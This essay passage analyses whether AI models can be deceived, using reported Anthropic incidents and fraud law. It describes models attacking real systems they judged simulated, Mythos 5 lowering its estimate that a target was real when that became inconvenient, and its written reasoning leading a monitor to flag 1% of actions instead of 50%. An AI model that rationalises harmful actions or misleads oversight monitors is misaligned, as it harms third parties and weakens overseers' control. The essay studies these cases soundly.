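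This doesn't tell us how often the models suspect a test in general, because Anthropic looked only at what they had written in the harmful runs. The automated system was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and its messages may have seemed machine-written. The models that suspected a test were right this time, because the environment was simulated.

So Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing whether it was true or false. Anthropic suggests that because many training environments are simulations, a model may lean towards concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. This would be a training-deployment shift, as when everybody claims to be a nurse, but it can happen without anyone lying.

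If a model can doubt a claim, that supports the case that it can be deceived, because it is hard to see what it would mean for a system that never rejected anything to take a falsehood as true. Mythos 5 wrote that one website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet" and then argued itself out of the idea, which at least has the form of weighing a claim against evidence. But that form isn't enough to show that the model has beliefs, since a novel can depict a detective weighing evidence without itself believing anything about the murder.

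We need to know whether the doubt responds to evidence and affects what the model does. Mythos 5 does badly on both counts. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. The questioner asked why it was going ahead, given that it had said it wouldn't do this to a real target. It replied that 5 had been "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent, although it had learned nothing new about the target. An estimate that falls when it becomes inconvenient isn't much like a degree of belief. When the researchers challenged admissions like this, Mythos 5 switched to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated in 56 percent of cases, and stopped or scaled back its plans in 7 percent. The research model's doubts had more effect on its behavior, since it ran tests to settle them and eventually acted on the answer.

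Someone could also deceive a doubting model by persuading it that a true warning is just part of a staged scenario, a kind of deception that a credulous model isn't open to.

### The monitor that read the reasoning

Mythos 5's written reasoning may have misled another model more clearly than the prompt misled Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the record of the incident to a monitor, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 instructed to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left everything else, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

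This case includes the comparison that is missing from the espionage case. Removing the false statement that the environment was simulated changed the monitor's verdict, so we know the statement had an effect. We would need to measure the monitor's activations to learn whether it took the statement as true or merely gave less weight to actions that came with an excuse. Intention is again the doubtful condition. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading or tried to hide what it did. One small result points the other way, because Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

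A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of whether it was misled, but it isn't conclusive. Models don't write down everything that affects their output, and they can write a justification for something they would have done anyway.

### Checking claims outside the conversation

A real security tester and a spy can send identical messages, as Alice and Bob did, so someone has to check who the user is by other means. Anthropic did this with its earlier Mythos Preview model, which Kumari reports was available only to organisations the company trusted. A spy can still steal a trusted organisation's account, but that is harder than lying in a message about who they are.

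Developers can also look across conversations. In the espionage campaign, each task seemed harmless on its own, and the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the group. Claude couldn't have detected this pattern from any single task.

Claims about the setting are easier to check because the developer controls it. An engineer can check a prompt's claim that there is no internet access by trying to connect before the test begins. Anthropic acknowledges that this would have helped, as would watching the runs live or stating clearly which systems were part of the exercise.

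Some safeguards work whatever the model believes. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have stopped all three July incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, because they block offensive exercises regardless of who is asking or why. They would also block honest testers, which is why developers switch them off for evaluations and why the identity check matters. Removing the written reasoning before the record goes to a monitor improved monitoring of Mythos 5 but would have made it worse for the research model. That model's actions looked so much like an ordinary exercise that the monitor caught them only because the model wrote about the harm.

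Telling the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty also helped. It then did so every time within four turns of losing its original target, before the question of what was real had come up. The early version of Opus 4.6 already had a command for ending a task. It tried to give up eight times, but another misconfiguration had broken the command.

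## Does it matter in law or ethics whether a model was deceived?

Suppose a railway company lets a language model pay refunds to passengers whose trains ran late. Bob's train ran on time, but he tells the model it was two hours late, and the model pays him £40. The company loses £40 whether or not the model believes him. Courts and legislators dealt with this problem long before language models existed, because people cheated vending machines and bank computers.

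### A machine has no mind

In 1903 an English judge, Mr Justice Buckley, defined deceit much as philosophers traditionally have. He said that to deceive is to make a man believe "that a thing is true which is false", and that the deceiver must know it is false. The article *The Fraud Act 2006* (2007) quotes this definition and a later judge's remark that a deception requires a person who has been deceived.

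The later judge was ruling on the case of a man who ate a meal in a restaurant, decided not to pay, and stayed at his table until the waiter went into the kitchen before leaving. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by a bare majority that he had evaded the debt by deception, because staying at the table gave the impression that he meant to pay. A person could therefore deceive without saying anything, but only if there was somebody who could form the wrong impression.

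The Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), a report by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, says that nobody can deceive a machine, because it has no mind and so can't believe anything. If a person gave false information to a machine and it handed over property, prosecutors could usually charge him with theft. But if it provided a service, he might have committed no offence. The report's example is someone who pays an internet provider through its website with card details he has no right to use.

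*Davies v Flackett*, the 1973 case usually cited for the principle that a machine cannot be deceived, is weaker support for it than its reputation suggests. A published summary gives the principle but adds that it may not hold under the Theft Acts, which contained the deception offences. In 2004, in an extradition case about misused passwords, the High Court said that *Davies v Flackett* was not authority for the principle. The passwords had also deceived people, so the 2004 case did not depend on the machine alone. Lawyers had nevertheless come to treat the principle as settled, and the law changed partly because of it.

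### Shop assistants who didn't care

Payment cards caused difficulty even though a person accepted them. In *Charles*, a man with an overdrawn account used cheques and a cheque card to buy chips at a gambling club. The card guaranteed that the bank would pay, so the club's manager had no reason to ask about the man's account. The manager testified that the club made no enquiries. In *Lambie*, a woman who had exceeded her credit limit bought goods in a shop whose manager insisted that the state of the account did not interest her.

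The House of Lords decided that both customers had obtained what they wanted by deception, because neither manager would have accepted the card if they had known that the customer had no authority to use it. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1999) calls this "constructive deception" and objects that the judges used a fact about causation to attribute to the managers a state of mind they didn't have. It argues that deception should mean causing a false belief, "a psychological fact".

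In another case, a waiter planned to sell his own wine to hotel guests as though it were the hotel's. The court asked whether a hypothetical, reasonably honest and intelligent guest would have bought the wine if told the truth. The Law Commission thought a jury should ask instead whether the waiter meant to deceive anyone.

The same objection applies to some claims about language models. Suppose a researcher runs a model with and without a false statement in its context, finds that the answers differ, and concludes that the model believed the statement. The comparison shows that the statement affected the answers, but it doesn't show that the model had a false belief. Similarly, the gambling club would probably have refused the card if it had known the card was unauthorised, but that doesn't show that its manager had a false belief.

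The Commission also describes a customer who says, "I'm overdrawn, so I had better use my cheque card just in case". Few shop assistants would refuse him. He has deceived nobody in the shop, but he harms the bank as much as a customer who says nothing. The Commission therefore suggested a separate offence of making somebody else liable for a debt without the right to do so. The bank was the real victim, and the prosecution would not have to prove anything about the shop assistant's beliefs.

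### False statements to machines

Parliament could have extended the meaning of "deception" to cover machines. It had done something similar in 1981, when it provided that a forger could "induce" a machine to accept a false document. The Law Commission tried this approach in a discussion paper in 2000 but dropped it after the responses, because stretching the word would have caused new difficulties in ordinary cases with human victims. Of the 28 respondents to its earlier plan for a theft-like offence instead, only the civil liberties group Liberty disagreed, arguing that there is nearly always a human who is deceived.

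The Commission recommended an offence of obtaining services by any dishonest act intended to avoid payment, whether or not the act deceives anybody. Its best argument compared a thief who puts a foreign coin in a vending machine with one who opens the machine with a screwdriver. The first has arguably told the machine something false and the second hasn't, but it would be absurd to punish them differently for that reason. It also shouldn't matter whether someone enters a paid website with another person's password or finds a way round the password screen.

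Parliament went further in the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain something or cause a loss, even if the gain or loss never happens. The representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person knows that it is, or might be. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, it is "immaterial" whether a merchant who accepts a misused card is deceived, so the difficulty in *Charles* no longer arises. A person also makes a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. One example in the notes is entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

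The Act made the offence depend on what the fraudster does and intends rather than on what happens to the victim. The paper *The Fraud Act 2006* describes this as a change from a "result crime" to a "conduct crime". It identifies earlier legal intervention as an advantage, but criticises the new offence for relying heavily on the disputed concept of dishonesty.

The Act covers crime, but a company that wants its money back has to sue. In 2007 Renault's British importer sued a firm called Fleetpro and its only director, Russell Thoms, over a discount scheme for airline pilots. Thoms had placed 217 orders in ten months, only three of them for people who qualified. He emailed each order, with a code for the scheme, to a sales executive, and an assistant typed it into a computer, after which no human considered whether the order qualified.

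The judge held that a fraudulent misrepresentation can be made to a machine acting for the claimant. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, he required that the machine be "set up to process certain information" in a way it wouldn't process the correct information. This test doesn't refer to belief. The judge also treated the falsehood as told to Renault, not to the computer.

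Renault still lost, because it had made a profit on every car and couldn't prove any loss. Two of its employees had either understood what was going on or closed their eyes to what was "blindingly obvious", but that wasn't why the claim failed. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor, noted that the court also had no power to make Fleetpro hand over its profits. Deceit through a machine may therefore be possible in law even when the victim recovers nothing.

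Many American criminal statutes avoid the question in another way. cyb3rcrim3's *Defrauding a machine* (2007), a legal blog post about the Renault case, points out that they make it a crime to use a computer as part of a scheme to defraud. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the scheme worked or that the computer believed anything. This wording is modelled on an 1872 federal mail fraud statute, under which a swindler commits the offence as soon as he mails the letter, even if nobody reads it. The blog post adds that the question might still arise in an American civil case, where the claimant would have to prove that "someone" was defrauded.

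### A deception that needs no falsehood

In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Crimes Act defines deception to include conduct that causes a computer or other machine to make "a response that the person is not authorised to cause it to make". Under this definition, a thief who uses a screwdriver on a machine might deceive it, just as a thief who uses a foreign coin might.

*Moore v R* (2016) tested the definition. A young man had opened an account at St George Bank, and a member of staff had wrongly recorded that a "relationship officer" would approve or refuse his overdrafts. No officer was assigned, so nobody stopped him from withdrawing money he didn't have. According to the law firm Stacklaw, he owed the bank $2.18 million by the time it noticed. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for obtaining a financial advantage by deception.

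The Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted him. He hadn't told the bank anything false, so the prosecution needed the extended definition, which depended on whether he had authority to make the withdrawals. The account's printed terms provided for overdrafts, with fees and daily interest. Gregoire and Nedim note that under the same terms the bank had no obligation to allow a customer to overdraw. But it had allowed each withdrawal, and the court concluded that he was authorised, so although he had been dishonest, he had not deceived the bank even in the extended sense.

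The outcome depended on a contract, so nobody had to ask what state the computer was in. For a language model, this approach would raise the question of who decides which responses are authorised. A bank's computer follows fixed rules, but a company may give a model some discretion. If the model's instructions say "use your judgement about refunds", a customer who talks it into an unusually generous refund might argue that the company authorised it in advance.

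### Three refunds

Like Bob, Carol and Dan get refunds they aren't owed from the railway company's model. Carol, whose train was also on time, adds to her request a meaningless string of characters that happens to make the model pay. Dan admits that his train was on time but truthfully describes his miserable week, and the model pays him against the company's rules. The entries in the table are inferences, because nobody wrote the legal rules with language models in mind.

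| Rule | Does it require a false belief? | Bob's lie | Carol's string | Dan's true story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of 1903 | Yes | Covered only if the model can have beliefs and believed him | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | No | Covered if he was dishonest and wanted the money | Perhaps | Not covered |
| *Renault v Fleetpro* | No | Covered if the company can prove a loss | Perhaps | Not covered |
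| New South Wales definition | No | Covered | Covered if she had no authority | Depends on the company's terms |

Carol's case is uncertain under English law because a representation can be implied. A person who hands over a credit card implies that he has authority to use it, and a person who requests a refund may imply that she is owed one. If so, Carol's request is false even though the string means nothing. Dan implies no such thing, so he is like the customer who admits to being overdrawn.

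The Renault test is harder to apply to a language model than to Renault's computer, which would always apply the discount when it received the right code. A model may only become more likely to comply. In the earlier example about drug doses, the chatbot answered 42 percent of the time after Bob's claim to be a nurse and 18 percent of the time without it. Assume that the claim never prevented an answer he would otherwise have received. Then the share of his answers that he owes to the lie is

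$$\frac{0.42 - 0.18}{0.42} \approx 57\% .$$

But the judge compared false information with correct information, not with silence. If Bob had said he wasn't a nurse, and the chatbot had been certain of it, it would have answered him only 10 percent of the time. That makes the share (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.42, or about 76 percent. Both figures are above half, roughly what a claimant in an English civil case must show, but with slightly different numbers the two comparisons would lead to different verdicts. Both can be measured from the model's outputs alone.

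Measurements of activations would probably matter less. Suppose researchers found that the model represented Bob's story about the train as false and paid him anyway. Bob might argue that he had deceived nobody. The judge in the Renault case relied on a 1914 ruling that someone who lies to a victim's agent can't defend himself by saying the agent knew the truth. If courts treated a model like an agent in this respect, Bob's argument would fail. The company shouldn't lose its claim just because its model represented his story as false.

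### Jumping the queue

In all these cases the law protects the company that uses the machine. Other people can be affected too, as the Oxford ethicist and doctor Dominic Wilkinson points out in an article about lying to chatbots. A patient is waiting for a non-urgent operation, and the hospital's chatbot asks whether his symptoms have got worse or keep him awake. The true answer to both questions is no, but he wonders whether to say yes, since it might move him up the list and he isn't talking to a real person.

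Wilkinson thinks the strongest reason not to lie is fairness. If the patient moves up the list, somebody else moves down and has to wait longer, whether the chatbot believed the lie, merely produced a higher priority score after reading it, or passed the answers to a clerk without processing them. The wrong would be just as great if the patient had got the same result with a meaningless string.

A person may also be deceived later in the process. A surgeon who reads "symptoms worse" next to the patient's name forms a false belief because of what the patient typed. Liberty's point that some human being is nearly always deceived applies well here, because people still act on the chatbot's output. It applies less well to the refund, which the model pays by itself.

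Such lies may be more common when people know they are dealing with a machine. In one experiment that Wilkinson describes, people tossed a coin several times and were paid more if they reported more heads. Cheating was three times as common when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a human, although the experimenters offered the same money in both cases. If the result carries over to hospitals and insurers, an organisation that replaces a receptionist with a chatbot should expect more false answers, even if the chatbot detects lies as well as the receptionist did.

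### Kant and the robot at the door

Another reason to be honest concerns the liar. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, and critics have long asked whether he would forbid lying to a murderer who is looking for his victim. Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* (2020) replaces the murderer with a talking robot that a tyrannical government has sent from door to door to find an innocent family. The family is hiding in your house, and the question is whether you may tell the robot that nobody is there.

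The article reports replies from three Kant scholars, who all said that Kant didn't count every deliberate falsehood as a lie. In his sense, a lie also has to dishonour something of moral importance, chiefly the speaker's duty to himself or his duty to uphold the system of law. Two also stressed that Kant wasn't offering a formula that settles each case without judgement. None gave a definite answer about the robot.

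Philosophy Talk then applies the two duties. The duty to uphold the law doesn't forbid the falsehood, because laws that punish a family for its ethnicity aren't worth upholding. The duty to oneself is less clear. Having to lie to a robot may be degrading, but perhaps because of the situation rather than the act. Philosophy Talk concludes that you may say the falsehood if you have a good enough reason to do it with a clear conscience, and that saving the family is such a reason.

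Neither duty is owed to the robot, so this argument doesn't depend on whether the robot can have a false belief. What the speaker thinks he is doing may matter more. Someone who believes that a chatbot can understand and trust him, and lies to it for fun, is practising deception even if he is wrong about the chatbot. A programmer who types the same words to test a filter is not practising deception, or at least not in a way that reflects badly on her.

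Wilkinson makes a related argument about virtue. Honesty is partly a habit, he argues, so a person who gets used to lying to chatbots may find it easier to lie to people. He presents this as a worry, and allows that different standards may turn out to be appropriate for chatbots. The coin-toss experiment doesn't settle whether the habit would spread. It shows that people are more willing to cheat a machine than a person, which could mean that they keep the two kinds of conversation separate. Poker is only a partial comparison, because the hospital hasn't agreed to false answers about symptoms in the way that players agree to bluffing, which few people think makes them dishonest at work.

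### What would it take to wrong a model?

If we lie to a person, we may wrong her even if the lie does no harm, because we fail to respect her ability to reason and decide for herself. Wilkinson says it isn't clear that we can "deceive or wrong" a chatbot, because chatbots don't have a mind or an ability to reason.

However, deceiving something doesn't necessarily wrong it. On Thormann's definition, closing a warm hand around a thermostat's sensor might deceive the thermostat, but nobody would say that this wrongs it. A male firefly that flies towards a predator's flash is a better candidate for a victim. But suppose a biologist imitates the flash with a small lamp, watches the male arrive, and lets him go. She has deceived him in the functional sense, but if we object, it will be because she wasted his energy or kept him from a mate, not because he was wrong about the lamp.

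A lie doesn't have to succeed to wrong someone, either. In the earlier example, Nicole didn't believe Sophie's lie about her homework, but she can still complain that Sophie tried to manipulate her. If a lie could wrong a language model, the wrong might not depend on whether the model accepted that particular lie. The probes and steering experiments would then help answer the more general question of whether the model has any capacities that a lie could disrespect.

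There are two main views of what a model would need for deception to wrong it. On one view it would need interests, so that things can go better or worse for it. On the other it would need agency, meaning that it can weigh reasons and act on its conclusions. Both views also require moral status, which means that the model's interests or agency matter for their own sake and not just for their effects on others.

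If deceiving a model matters because of the model's interests, we have to say what the model itself loses by giving the wrong time. Skyrms's definition of deception raised the same problem for the forged timetable. The traveller loses an evening and the developer loses a customer, but a low score under the training objective isn't obviously bad for the model, since the objective is what the developer wanted. Somebody who thinks models have experiences could point to something like distress in a model that discovers it has been misled, but would first have to show that the model is distressed and not just producing text about distress.

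Agency is easier to investigate. Anthropic's internal research model, described earlier, ran tests to settle whether its internet connection was real and eventually acted on what it found. A false statement that interferes with that process interferes with something that at least resembles reasoning. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate that a target was real when the estimate became inconvenient, which is less like weighing reasons, though people do it too. But a chess program also weighs moves, and a player who sets a trap for it doesn't wrong it. A defender of the agency view would have to say what the research model has that the chess program lacks. One possible answer is that the model can represent that somebody is telling it something and can treat that person as trustworthy or not, so a lie exploits its trust in a way that a trap on a chessboard doesn't.

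It also isn't clear whom a lie would wrong. The victim might be the network, or it might be whatever reasons in one conversation. If it is the latter, a developer couldn't make amends by telling the same network the truth in a new conversation, just as someone couldn't apologise to one twin by speaking to the other.

People who are unsure whether deceiving a model matters can often be honest with it without giving up much. Telling the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty improved the model's behaviour and had no downside for Anthropic. The choice is harder when a falsehood serves an important purpose.

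### Testing a model under false pretences

The case for deceiving models in tests is based on safety. A developer needs to know what a model would do if it found a way into a hospital's computers, but can't responsibly let it into a real hospital to find out. If the developer tells the model the hospital is fake, the result may not show how the model would act towards a real one. A convincing imitation may therefore be the only safe way to get an answer, and people outside the company benefit if the answer leads it to delay a dangerous release.

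We accept similar reasoning about people in some circumstances. When the Law Commission was preparing its new fraud offence, newspapers asked for a special defence for journalists who go undercover to expose wrongdoing. The Commission thought this defence was unnecessary because a jury was unlikely to call such conduct dishonest if nobody could morally blame the journalist, and prosecutors could take the public interest into account. If a good enough purpose can excuse deceiving a person, who certainly has moral status, it should be able to excuse deceiving a model, which may have none.

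But an undercover journalist usually deceives people she already suspects, and they can complain afterwards. Neither is true of a model. Researchers who deceive human volunteers normally tell them the truth at the end, and a tester could do the same in every deceptive test of a model. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange revealing that the conversation about chakras was an evaluation, Gemma's factuality readings partly recovered. Whether such an exchange would make amends for anything depends on the same unsettled questions about what the model is.

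There is also a practical objection, which holds even if nobody can wrong a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's training includes 1,000 tasks with a warning that the target is a real person who has nothing to do with the exercise. In 990 of them the warning is part of a staged scene. If the model has learned these proportions and has no other clues, then when it reads the warning it should put the probability that the person is real at

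$$\frac{10}{10 + 990} = 1\% .$$

When the warning is true, the model will have good reason to ignore it. If the developer used only ten staged warnings, the probability that a warning is true would be 50 percent. The same problem arises when everybody claims to be a nurse, except that here the developer has made the words worthless. Tests that never enter the training data don't have this effect directly, though published accounts of them may still end up in the training data of later models.

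False statements to a model can hurt other people more directly, as the July incidents at Anthropic showed. The organisations whose systems the models broke into had an interest in the models having accurate information, regardless of what the models themselves were owed. That information might not have stopped every model.

A tester can sometimes avoid telling a model an outright falsehood. Patients in a drug trial know that some of them will receive a placebo, but not which ones. Similarly, a developer could tell a model that some of its tasks are simulated, that it won't be told which, and that it should treat every target as real unless the operator says otherwise. The model then has no false statement to accept, and it has a reason to be careful when it is unsure. However, the test then measures how the model behaves under that instruction. To learn how it behaves without the instruction,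 when it is convinced that the hospital is real, the developer still has to convince it.
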